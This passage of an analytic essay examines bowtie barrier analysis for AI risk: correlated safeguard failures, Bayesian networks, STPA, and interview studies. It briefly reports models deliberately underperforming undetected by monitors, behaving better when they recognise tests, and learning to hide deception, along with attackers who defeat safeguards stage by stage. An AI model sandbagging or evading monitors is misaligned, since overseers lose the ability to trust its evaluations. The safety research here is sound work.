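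Rules and judges may not fail so independently under other conditions. In one part of the data, which covered areas the rules were not written for, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. On a third party's test set, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of rules and judge in each pair were about midway between independence and complete dependence. Nobody was adapting attacks to get past the safeguards, and Yang warns that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

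Some of the judges' joint failures may have occurred because certain actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang could not separate this cause from others, and estimates of its share ranged from 32% to 62%. The joint miss rate matters to a developer whatever the cause, but switching to another company's judge will not help much if the actions are hard for every judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two safeguards that examine the same input:

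P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If both rates are 0.1 and ρ is 0.4, both safeguards fail together 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of the time. This is more than four times the 1% expected if the failures were independent, but less than half the 10% failure rate of one safeguard alone, so the second safeguard still helps.

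Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards against attackers that adapted to each one. Some harmful requests were easier to get past any safeguard, and this explained much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. The remaining correlation was too uncertain for them to say whether any two safeguards shared a weakness. They conclude that a safeguard's strength and its independence from others both depend on the attacker, so a value of ρ from one set of attacks may be wrong for another.

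### Shared causes of failure in AI safeguards

The table below lists causes that could weaken several AI safeguards at once. The remedies are suggestions and would need testing.

| Shared cause | What it could weaken together | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One base model | Refusals, classifiers and monitors built from it | Add a different kind of check, such as fixed limits on permissions |
| One training method | Refusals and the model's acceptance of correction | Add a barrier outside the model |
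| One vendor | Monitoring, account checks and shutdown that use the same systems | Separate the systems, login details and staff |
| Commercial pressure | Release thresholds, staffing and repairs | Give an outside body the power to stop a release |
| A model that recognises tests | The evidence for several barriers | Compare test results with behaviour in real use |
| An attacker who retries | Any barrier that reveals why an attempt failed | Limit attempts; suspend accounts |

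*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines weaknesses shared by techniques for making AI models behave as intended. It opens with an example of how much correlation between failures could matter. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases when their failures always coincide.

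Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another uses ratings from an AI model instead, and a third has a weaker AI model supervise the training of a stronger one. These three techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into current training, but Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all of them:

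- the model's abilities become extreme or increase suddenly
- the model learns early in training to hide its real aims
- training on a narrow harmful task causes bad behaviour elsewhere
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- the model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations

AI debate and representation engineering are a more promising combination. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, at least one of the two techniques withstands each of the seven conditions except dangerous generalisation, which could defeat both.

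These are exploratory judgements, and some are inconsistent. For example, according to the text, a technique called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. Identifying a shared weakness also doesn't measure how correlated the failures are, since two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions.

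Commercial pressure may make the overlap worse. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" for the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. In their analysis, the techniques with the lowest safety tax overlap most, while two of those with the fewest weaknesses have a high one. A company that adds only safeguards with a low safety tax may therefore end up with several that fail under the same conditions.

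A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, because it can mislead developers about their barriers. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test could make several barriers look more reliable than they are, even if they shared no parts.

A persistent attacker can get past barriers even if their random failures are independent. Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker can use what they learned from their first 100 failures in the next attempt. Suppose two barriers each let through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns nothing from failure needs 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who can tell which barrier blocked an attempt, and can reuse what got past the first while working on the second, needs only about 200. Alotaibi and Ahmed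 cite research in which attackers defeated a series of safeguards one stage at a time.

### Independence as a requirement

Defenders of the bowtie reply that the method requires barriers to be independent rather than simply assuming that they are. Under the CCPS and Energy Institute criteria, two AI judges that often fail together do not count as two barriers, so a team that draws them as two has misapplied the method. This is a fair defence of the published guidance, but independence is hard to check.

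An inspector can find a shared sensor or power cable by looking at the equipment, but no similar inspection would reveal that two groups of programmers will misunderstand the same calculation. A team has to test the barriers together by collecting the harmful cases that the first one misses and counting how many the second one stops. In Yang's experiment, one judge missed about 59 dangerous actions, a miss rate of 10.5%. The second judge missed about one in ten of all the dangerous actions, but it missed 29 of those 59, or about half.

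This kind of test needs more cases when the first barrier is good, so joint failures are hardest to measure in the systems that developers most want to rely on. If the first barrier misses only one harmful case in 1,000, the team needs about 59,000 harmful cases to collect 59 misses.

A yes-or-no requirement for independence also handles partial dependence poorly. Counting Yang's two judges as independent barriers gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%, and counting them as a single barrier gives 10.5%. The observed rate of 5.2% is far from both. The CCPS and Energy Institute glossary excludes "significant" common failures, but teams must still decide how much dependence is significant.

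### Does a picture need independence?

The second reply is that a qualitative bowtie does not multiply probabilities. This is true, and a team that uses the diagram only to find unprotected paths does not need its barriers to be independent. But the objection applies fully to calculations such as the 12.8% estimate of loss of control, which multiplies the failure probabilities of the barriers on each line as if they failed independently.

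A bowtie diagram can still mislead people who judge a path by the number of barriers on it. Suppose a developer has three AI judges and can add either a fourth judge or a set of rules, each of which would add one box to the diagram. In three of Yang's four groups of three judges, 19 to 25 dangerous actions got past all three judges, again counting those sent for human review as missed. The rules stopped 17 to 22 of these, while a fourth judge stopped at most six.

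A third reply is that teams can show dependence on the diagram by adding the shared cause as an escalation factor to every barrier it affects. This works for causes the team knows about, but the same cause may appear on several side branches with nothing to connect them. A separate table with shared causes in the rows and barriers in the columns makes the connection easier to see.

Incident records can help fill in that table. *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management by Applying Proactive Incident Investigation*, a paper on oil and gas safety, names human factors and organisational deficiencies as common causes of barrier failure. It recommends investigating each failed barrier individually instead of waiting for a major accident. An AI developer could do the same for every harmful request that gets past its refusal training, including those that a classifier later blocks. If different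 barriers kept failing for the same reason, the developer would have found a shared cause before all of them failed at once.

### A small Bayesian network

The most technical reply is to include dependence between barriers in the calculation. Touzet and colleagues discuss two ways to do this, Bayesian networks and copulas, and note that published attempts to quantify risk tend to overlook dependence.

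A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that point to it. For example, a developer might use the same base model for refusal training and for a separate classifier, and some attackers might disguise their requests in a way that this base model handles badly. The network would then have arrows from "unfamiliar disguise" to both "refusal fails" and "classifier fails".

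| | With the disguise (10% of attacks) | Without it (90% of attacks) | Overall PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Classifier fails | 55% | 5% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently once it is known whether the attacker used the disguise. The chance that both fail is then:

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 3.25%

Multiplying the two overall PFDs would give 1%, less than a third of this.

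The network can also update one barrier's PFD after another fails. The disguise is present in 10% of all attacks, but in 55% of those that get past the refusal (0.1 × 0.55 / 0.1). The chance that the classifier will also fail on an attack that gets past the refusal is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 32.5%, compared with its usual 10%. A developer that saw more refusal failures than expected would therefore have reason to distrust the classifier too, even before retesting it.

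The example also shows why the more reliable of two classifiers may be the worse choice. Suppose the developer replaces the classifier with one built from a different base model. The new classifier fails on 20% of attacks that use the disguise and 10% of the others, so its overall PFD is 11%, slightly worse than the old classifier's. But the chance that both barriers fail falls to 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.55%, less than half the earlier figure.

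An analyst can use a copula to model how strongly the barriers' failures are linked without identifying the cause. For two barriers with PFDs of 0.1, a Gaussian copula (a common type) with a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint failure rate of about 3.2%. This is almost the same as the network's result, but the developer can't tell from the copula what to change. Copulas that give similar results for ordinary conditions can also give different results for extreme ones, which matters when estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

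Both methods still need figures that may not exist. IEC 31010 notes that the probabilities in a Bayesian network generally come from expert judgement, and that a network with wrong inputs can still give a believable answer. The number of inputs also doubles with each yes-or-no cause that affects a barrier, so a barrier with ten such causes needs 1,024 failure probabilities, one for each combination. A team would have to limit the network to a few important causes or make simplifying assumptions about how causes combine.

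A network also treats barriers as independent with respect to any cause that the team has left out. The team can add an "unknown cause" event that always defeats both barriers, and calculate how common it would have to be to change a decision. If the developer in the example will accept a joint failure rate of 5%, the original pair of barriers meets that limit only if unknown causes affect no more than about 1.8% of attacks. The team would then need evidence that unknown causes are at least that rare, which it cannot get from tests designed around the causes it already knows.

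## Which AI risks does a bowtie fail to capture?

A Bayesian network can correct a bowtie's arithmetic, but its arrows still run one way, from causes to harm. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) objects to this one-way chain. She lists the bowtie among tools that rest on the outdated assumption that accidents happen when a component or a person fails and the failure leads to others. Engineers who accept this assumption look for parts that might break and put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson argues that more and more accidents come from interactions among parts that all work as designed, especially where software is in control. Software does not wear out, but it does what its developers intended even when that is wrong for the situation.

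### An explosion in which the safeguards worked

Her main example is Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014 during a restart after maintenance. The accident developed in this order:

1. Operators warmed the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas.
2. The liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare, which disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out of it.
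3. The closed line also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose.
4. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat.
5. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

Leveson stresses that no protective device failed before the vessels burst. Operators and designers all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

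A bowtie could have revealed part of the problem. Under the CCPS and Energy Institute criteria, relief devices that are too small for the pressure are not effective barriers, even if they open as designed. A team could also have shown the closed flare line as an escalation factor for gas venting. But closing that line was itself a barrier against liquid in the flare, and the team might have drawn it on a different bowtie. The team also would not have included a reaction that everyone thought impossible.

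AI safeguards can interfere with one another in a similar way. Safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion, though those safeguards may well have worked as designed.

### Are barriers just dominoes?

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends barrier models against Leveson's earlier book. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the Swiss cheese model as a reinvention of an old theory that compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that the fall of the first domino is *sufficient* to bring down the last, but the failure of the first barrier does not knock over the second, which will normally stop the accident. Each barrier failure is only *necessary*, meaning the accident would not have happened without it. He adds that Reason's full model also includes the organisational conditions behind these failures,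 which may have existed for years.

Hopkins is right about the dominoes, and the same defence applies to the bowtie. But that defence doesn't fully answer the Moerdijk example, where a safeguard that worked helped cause the explosion. A bowtie prompts a team to ask how each barrier might fail, but not what else will happen when it works.

Another objection to the Swiss cheese model, from lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, is that it leaves out "migration to states of high risk". An organisation can drift towards an accident while each day looks much like the one before. Several AI risks develop in this way.

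### Three risks that are hard to draw

The table shows an attempt at a bowtie for each of three such risks. All three are original illustrations.

| | Competition between developers | Gradual handover of decisions | Feedback between a model and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A highly capable model | AI that makes decisions for an organisation | An assistant that learns from users' ratings |
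| Threat | A rival plans an earlier release | Staff hand over another decision | Users give agreement high ratings |
| Preventive barrier | Tests that can block a release | Staff review the AI's decisions | Review of each new version |
| Top event | A developer releases an unsafe model | People can no longer take decisions back | The assistant encourages a dangerous belief |
| Consequence | Misuse or an accident | Harmful decisions that nobody can reverse | Users act on the belief |
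| Where the bowtie breaks | Each release puts pressure on the rival | No single handover causes the top event | Users' stronger beliefs change their next ratings |

A team can include **competition** by adding commercial pressure as an escalation factor on every barrier, but this treats the pressure as external when developers create it for each other. Suppose one developer tests a new model for 12 weeks, and each developer then tests for 10% less time than its rival last did. After ten such cuts, none of which looks reckless by itself, testing takes 12 × 0.9¹⁰, or about four weeks.

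A fixed performance standard of 12 weeks would expose the first cut, so the bowtie helps somewhat, unless the company keeps revising the standard to match its rival's. An agreement between the companies could stop the decline, but neither company's diagram shows the relationship between them. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, propose studying such patterns with system dynamics, a method for modelling how behaviour changes over time. They argue that most accident analysis is too focused on events to capture them well.

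**Gradual handover** is harder to draw in a bowtie. Some researchers fear that people will lose control slowly, by depending more and more on AI, without any sudden escape. As with the two fuel deliveries, no single handover could cause the top event on its own, but here there are thousands of handovers spread over years. The barrier of human review also weakens as the AI improves, because staff gradually lose the ability to review decisions they no longer make.

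A team could still use part of the diagram if it chose a top event that it can test, such as "the hospital cannot run for two days without its AI system". A drill would show whether this had already happened. However, every hospital might pass its own drill by planning to call in the same few retired doctors, who could not cover all the hospitals if their AI systems failed together.

A bowtie fails to capture **feedback** because its lines run only from left to right. Users who like being agreed with reward the assistant for agreeing. The next version agrees more, which makes those users surer of themselves and keener on agreement. Suppose the share of conversations in which an assistant endorses a false belief is one percentage point too high, and each update multiplies this excess by 1.1. After 24 updates, the excess is almost ten points. If reviewers remove a fifth of the excess at each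 update, the multiplier falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after 24 updates the excess is below 0.05 points.

A correction that removes only a fifth of a problem would not count as a preventive barrier in a bowtie, because it cannot stop the threat on its own. In a feedback loop, the same correction applied every round can be enough to keep the problem from growing. Conversely, a barrier that looks strong in one round can be too weak to stop a loop from growing.

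These cases fit Leveson's claim better than Moerdijk does. The developers compete, the staff delegate work that the AI does well, and the users give honest ratings, so no part is broken.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson's alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process, the commands they send, and the feedback they receive. Next, the analyst asks when harm could result from giving each command, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of these unsafe actions, such as late feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the process. At Moerdijk, one unsafe command was to add heat. The operators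 believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, and nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used this approach to work out how people might lose control of a system that contains AI. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. They chose a simple arrangement in which people send commands to the system and receive feedback from it. Some of their scenarios need no broken equipment:

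- The operators know that they should switch the AI off but are unwilling to, because their organisation depends on it.
- Regulators relax a rule after a period without accidents, although the good record may have been luck.
- The AI acts faster than people can respond.
- The operators overestimate the AI and give it work that is beyond its abilities.
- The AI refuses a command because it recognises that obeying would make the system unsafe.

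The first scenario shows most clearly what a bowtie could miss. A team would list the off switch as part of a barrier, test it every month and find that it worked. The team could add "managers are unwilling to use it" as an escalation factor, but analysts using STPA would find this problem more directly because they ask why someone might fail to give the command. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other method, so this contrast is an inference.

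A company could not tell from their results what to do. Their table traces each hazard to a command, a scenario and the characteristics of AI behind it, but has no columns for barriers, owners or tests. A manager would learn that staff might refuse to switch off a profitable system, but not who should have the authority to overrule them.

Barrett and colleagues also left out interactions between AI agents, AI that improves itself, malicious people, and most of the control that managers and regulators have over operators. They therefore cover little of the competition problem, although STPA could include it in a larger diagram. They tried the framework on an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chats, and found it straightforward to apply. They were judging their own method, so this is little evidence of whether other people would find the same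 hazards.

### What direct comparisons have found

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with older methods. The one she considers best compared it with HAZOP, a hazard study in which a team looks for possible deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. Experienced HAZOP and STPA teams separately analysed a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide, using only information from before it began operating. Neither team knew that an accident had later happened there.

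The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when one of the reactors tripped. Failure to shut it off had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the problem with less than half the people and time. This is good evidence that STPA can find hazards that experts miss with HAZOP, though it comes from one plant and a leading advocate of STPA. We can infer less about bowties from it, because a team normally draws a bowtie after a hazard study rather than in place of one.

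In *A Comparison of the Bow-Tie and STAMP Approaches*, Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues applied each method separately to the problem of keeping medical staff from leaving an instrument inside a patient after inserting a catheter into a large vein. They then compared and combined the results. They found that both methods added to what experts already knew. The bowtie showed which activities kept the controls working and who was responsible for each control. The STAMP analysis revealed safety constraints that the supervisor was not enforcing. They found it beneficial to combine the methods, and suggest that using each to inform the other could improve patient safety.

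An AI developer could combine STPA and bowtie analysis in the same way. If STPA showed that managers might be unwilling to switch off a profitable system, the developer could assign the bowtie's shutdown barrier to an owner outside the product team and require a tested fallback for customers.

Chin Ze Shen (zeshen), an oil and gas engineer who has drawn bowties for AI, thinks the criticisms of conventional techniques in Leveson's book may be fair only for very outdated practice. He notes that the oil and gas industry takes safety seriously but has not really adopted her methods, and that the general ideas feel similar whichever techniques an engineer uses. However, his comment mentions HAZOP, not the bowtie, and an industry's failure to adopt a method is weak evidence against it. The industry's own literature is less supportive of the older methods. A bulletin from the Institution of Chemical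 Engineers (IChemE) says that accident models usually assume that one thing simply causes another, while modern plants are complex and interlocking.

In a 2022 review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, Chin accepted that STAMP captures causes that a bowtie does not, but he struggled to see its relevance to machine learning, partly because there had been no large accidents to investigate. The Hugging Face intrusion has since weakened that argument. More seriously, STAMP depends on keeping a system within constraints, and he doubts that people could do this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.

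### Can methods for understood machines work for AI?

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* gives the personal views of an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. Refineries have decades of records and detailed models of how equipment fails, whereas AI developers have benchmarks. The engineer concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. This doubt applies to bowties as much as to STPA.

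According to the essay, some of the concepts are still useful, including the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. If developers train a model to pass a test for deception, they may teach it to hide deception better, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. For barrier management, this is a reason to keep some tests out of training.

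The engineer also keeps the industry's attitude to risk. A well-run refinery routinely accepts at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year from any one source. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The essay guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a massive investment in alignment research could together cut the risk by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Starting from 5%, the larger cut leaves 50 in a million, about 17 times the limit of 3 in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. These figures are too rough for a calculation, but the engineer would still advise against building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, because they probably could not contain a hostile one. Nearly all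 the protection would therefore be on the left side of a bowtie, which shows prevention.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), by a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that developers need a much deeper understanding of AI before they can apply the methods of high-reliability engineering to it. Engineers who build a bridge or a space probe know exactly what it must do and in what conditions. They have models that predict its behaviour, and they check those models against many tests. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because its value would lie in doing things that nobody had thought of. Yet the physicist thinks that this kind of rigour is the bare minimum for AGI, since people may not get a second chance.

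Readers of the post objected that engineers could start with narrower tasks, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The physicist answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. Another reader recommended STAMP because it only requires people to specify the outcomes they want to avoid. The post rejects a similar idea because a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the intent behind them.

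The objection is strongest for barriers that depend on the model's own motives, such as its willingness to accept correction, and weaker for those that people can test without understanding the model, such as the screening of DNA orders. Troynikov suggests applying reliability engineering to physical quantities such as computing power and electricity. A limit on electricity is easy to specify and measure, but it controls only the computers on that supply, and the meter will not detect a copy of the model running elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could work for AGI, but point out that an analysis might show a planned system to be uncontrollable, which would be a reason not to build it.

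## Who has used bowties for AI, and is there evidence that they help?

Several researchers have recommended bowties for AI, but there is little public evidence that AI companies use them. The bowties by Koessler and Schuett and by Touzet and colleagues are hypothetical examples of what a company could draw. In one well-documented case, 35 developers at IBM each filled in a bowtie during an interview in 2026. The interviewers wanted to learn about the developers' safeguards and were not testing the bowtie method.

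### Recommendation and use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the IEC 31010 standard lists the bowtie among its techniques, alongside fault trees and event trees. This listing gives the method credibility, but it doesn't show that anyone has applied it to a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time).

AI companies may not follow such standards closely. Campos and five co-authors (2025) write that current approaches in the AI industry often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and identify where the two agree and where they diverge.

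It is unclear whether any frontier developer's safety framework, system card or risk report from 2025 or 2026 contains a bowtie. A list of safeguards or test results would not count as one. Even a complete search of public documents might not show whether developers use bowties, because they have good reason to keep detailed ones from attackers.

### What the European and Chinese frameworks ask for

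AI companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets out several steps for each "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models:

1. The company writes scenarios for the risk (Measure 2.2).
2. It models the risk, starting from those scenarios and using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3).
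3. It estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4).
4. It describes the results in a report to the EU's AI Office (Measure 7.3).

Measure 3.3 does not specify a method, so a company could use a bowtie for the second step if it could defend the choice as state of the art. Defending it might be difficult for risks that arise from combinations of causes. For the third step, the company may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes the step easier.

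Other parts of the Code require information that a bowtie would contain. The company must allow a safety margin for someone circumventing, deactivating or subverting its safeguards, all of which are escalation factors in a bowtie. It must describe the limitations of each safeguard and explain who is responsible for managing the risk. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. But a company could supply all this in separate lists, and readers could then miss that two safeguards on the same path had the same limitation.

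Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI wrote a Chinese counterpart, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the framework's "E-T-C analysis" in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This analysis considers the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. These three factors would help a team with the left side of a bowtie. The threat source suggests the threats, the capability is part of the hazard, and the environment affects which barriers are available. The team would have to add the barriers itself, because none of the three factors describes one.

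The laboratory's later work is mostly model evaluations, but it also tests some safeguards. In version 1.5 of the same report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that one measure cut up to 62.36% from a score for how far models shift opinions. They also found that safety reminders and restrictions in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection when the agent changed its own memory and tools. In a bowtie, the first measure would not qualify as a preventive barrier because it only reduces the problem, and the second result is a reason to leave written instructions off the main line.

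### Thirty-five bowties at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. All of them had worked on AI agents for users, such as customer support or banking agents, and had tried to reduce the agents' risks.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about the product and its risks. During the interview, which lasted about 60 minutes, the developer discussed recent concerns, ranked five risks by importance, and then drew a bowtie on a shared online whiteboard. The last activity went in this order:

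1. The developer chose one of the ranked risks that the team had tried to reduce, and put it in the middle.
2. The developer listed its causes, then the controls that the team had applied to each.
3. The developer listed the consequences and who would suffer them, then the controls that could prevent or reduce each one.
4. For every control, the interviewer asked what difficulties and trade-offs the team had faced.

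Lee and colleagues pooled the controls from both sides of the diagrams, so their results do not show which were preventive and which were mitigating. The table lists the most relevant groups of controls and the number of developers who described each. The last column is original analysis that applies the CCPS and Energy Institute criteria.

| Control | Developers | Example | Verdict (own analysis) |
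|---|---|---|---|
| Predetermined actions or answers | 15 | A fixed workflow replaces free planning | Part of the design |
| Checks on the agent's actions | 14 | A second agent reviews the first one's explanation | Barrier only if a failed check stops the action |
| Ordinary software engineering | 14 | Backups, monitoring, code review | Mostly support for barriers |
| Visible traces and sources | 13 | Citations let users check a summary | Part of a barrier if users act on them |
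| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 11 | Software masks personal details | Barrier |
| Access control | 9 | The agent cannot send confidential sales data to a web search | Barrier |
| Limits on tools and the environment | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose | Part of the design |
| User approval | 7 | The agent asks before it runs a delete command | Barrier if users read the request |
| Timeouts | 3 | The agent stops after too many attempts | Barrier against endless tasks |

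The most common control was to make the agent less adaptable. Lee and colleagues see a tension in this, because developers reduce the risks of agents by removing the adaptability that makes them agents. One developer said that the more the team limited the tools, the less valuable the product became. An offshore engineer might be less troubled, because Norwegian regulations put safe and robust design before barriers, and a fixed workflow is a design of that kind. It makes the agent somewhat less useful, but it reduces risk without having to work at a critical moment.

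Ten of the developers also struggled to assess risks at all, often because they had no reliable set of correct answers to check the agent against. Thirteen said the field was too new to have mature controls. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, in many cases because the controls were themselves AI models. One said that with such a control, "you are introducing another point of failure". Another called the disclaimer they had put on their product "a crappy solution".

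Fifteen developers had limited ownership of a risk, for example because another team had built the faulty component. One agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. That team did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it. The Norwegian regulator describes the same split responsibility in the offshore industry. A barrier owner with authority over both teams could have ordered the repair.

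### What the interviews can and cannot show

The study shows that AI developers can fill in a simple bowtie in less than an hour if someone guides them, and that the questions draw out useful detail about their safeguards. It also describes the controls that product teams use in unusually concrete terms.

The study by Lee and colleagues provides almost no evidence about whether the bowtie helped the developers. They did not ask a second group to describe its controls without a diagram, and they did not check whether anyone changed a product afterwards. They note that all the participants came from one company and may have been more aware of risks than other developers. Each developer chose a risk that the team had already tried to reduce, so the diagrams could not show how many serious risks had no controls.

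The diagrams were simpler than those used in oil and gas. The interview questions covered difficulties with each control, but not escalation factors, a named owner or a test. Each diagram had a "risk" in the middle, and the options included "lack of AI agent transparency" and "reproducibility". These are lasting properties of a product rather than moments when someone loses control, so they would make poor top events. A developer who put "the agent deletes a customer's files" in the middle would have found it easier to decide which controls came before the event and which came after.

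The interviews also do not show how a frontier developer decides whether to release a model. The participants built products that use AI models. They were mainly concerned with reliability, security and adoption by customers, which are different problems from preventing a biological attack or a loss of control.

### AI inside an industrial barrier

Oil companies face the opposite problem, because they already have barriers and are now adding AI to them. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, work for the Norwegian oil company Equinor, which uses bowties to manage major accident risk. They distinguish three roles that an AI application can have:

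| Role | Example | How it could weaken the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| It is a technical element of the barrier | It shuts down equipment when an accident begins | It makes a wrong prediction and does not act |
| It affects how well a technical element works | It looks for signs that a barrier is deteriorating | Staff rely on it and miss a fault that it did not flag |
| It affects how well people do a safety-critical task | It explains a flood of alarms to an operator | The operator accepts a wrong diagnosis |

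The examples in the middle column come from Ringstad and colleagues, and those in the last column are based on the weaknesses they list. In the second and third roles, the AI application belongs on the side branch and is not itself a barrier element. It can be support, an escalation factor, or both at different times.

An application that has to recognise accidents is particularly difficult to train because, as Ringstad and colleagues point out, a facility has plenty of data from normal operation and very little from abnormal events. The model may therefore be least reliable in the situation the company installed it for. Its performance may also decline as conditions at the facility diverge from those in the training data. Shutdown valves deteriorate too, but engineers know roughly how often to test them.

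Operators who depend on an AI diagnosis may lose the skill to make their own, and would then be unable to take over when the application fails. Ringstad and colleagues think that many approaches to AI risk rely too heavily on human oversight as the final barrier. They recommend assessing an application together with the people and equipment around it, at the facility where it will be used, and repeating the assessment throughout its life.

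If the same application shuts down equipment and monitors the other barriers, a single fault could disable one barrier and hide a problem in the rest. The bowtie would show this only if the team added the application to every barrier it affected.

The paper is conceptual and contains no accident data or trial results. According to the paper, companies still need practical tools to apply the approach. It shows that an experienced user of bowties considers the method suitable for AI components in a well-understood facility. This is a much narrower claim than saying the method suits a frontier model.

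### Evidence from older industries

Oil, aviation and other industries have used bowties for decades, so they are the natural place to look for evidence that the method works. But companies mean different things by a bowtie, so a good result with one variant might not apply to another. De Ruijter and Guldenmund's review covered a range of variants, and Ricketts (2025) writes in *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis* that there is still no consistent approach to developing bowties.

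Lewis and Smith make the most direct claims of benefit. At a nuclear site, operating staff who knew little about the formal safety case joined bowtie workshops for its periodic review. Lewis and Smith report that the safety case and the real work matched each other better afterwards. Workshops for a rail network led to actions to strengthen particular controls. An oil and gas company reduced its safety documents from several volumes for each site to one, with the same level of detail.

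These cases make it plausible that bowties improve communication and reveal weak controls. But Lewis and Smith worked for a consultancy that applied the method, chose the cases themselves, and reported no before-and-after measurements. The benefits may also have come from the workshop discussions. Operators and safety staff might have found the same problems if they had spent a day discussing the same hazards using a good table instead of a bowtie.

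In one of the successes, an operating company drew bowties by hand at public meetings about gas wells near other people's land, and this "helped considerably" to persuade the public that it had the hazards under control. But the drawing would have been just as persuasive if the barriers had been in poor condition. An AI company could reassure a regulator in the same way, so Lewis and Smith's advice to follow the workshop with an audit is important.

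They also report that different groups may draw different bowties for the same event, but they consider this secondary as long as the assessment is complete and includes the main controls. This variation matters more when comparing two AI developers, because a difference between their diagrams might reflect who was in the workshop rather than what safeguards each developer has.

### Reading barrier performance from incident reports

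Ricketts used reports of real incidents to try to measure whether barriers worked. The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it receives more than 30,000 reports a year, more than its analysts can study in detail. Ricketts took reports about lithium batteries, which can catch fire on an aircraft, and labelled 1,300 of them by hand, which would have taken about 52 hours at roughly 25 reports an hour. He used the labelled reports to train and test a language model that finds each barrier in a report and classifies its performance as positive, negative or unclear.

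About 66% of the model's extractions were correct, but it found only 41% of those it should have found. It was therefore better at finding examples than at counting failures. Ricketts then ran it on 1,000 reports and compared the results with an existing bowtie:

- X-ray screening was on the bowtie, and many reports described it finding batteries.
- Cabin crew had cooled overheating devices in ice buckets, which were not on the bowtie as a barrier.
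- A document that tells the captain about dangerous goods often contained wrong information. It was not on the bowtie either.
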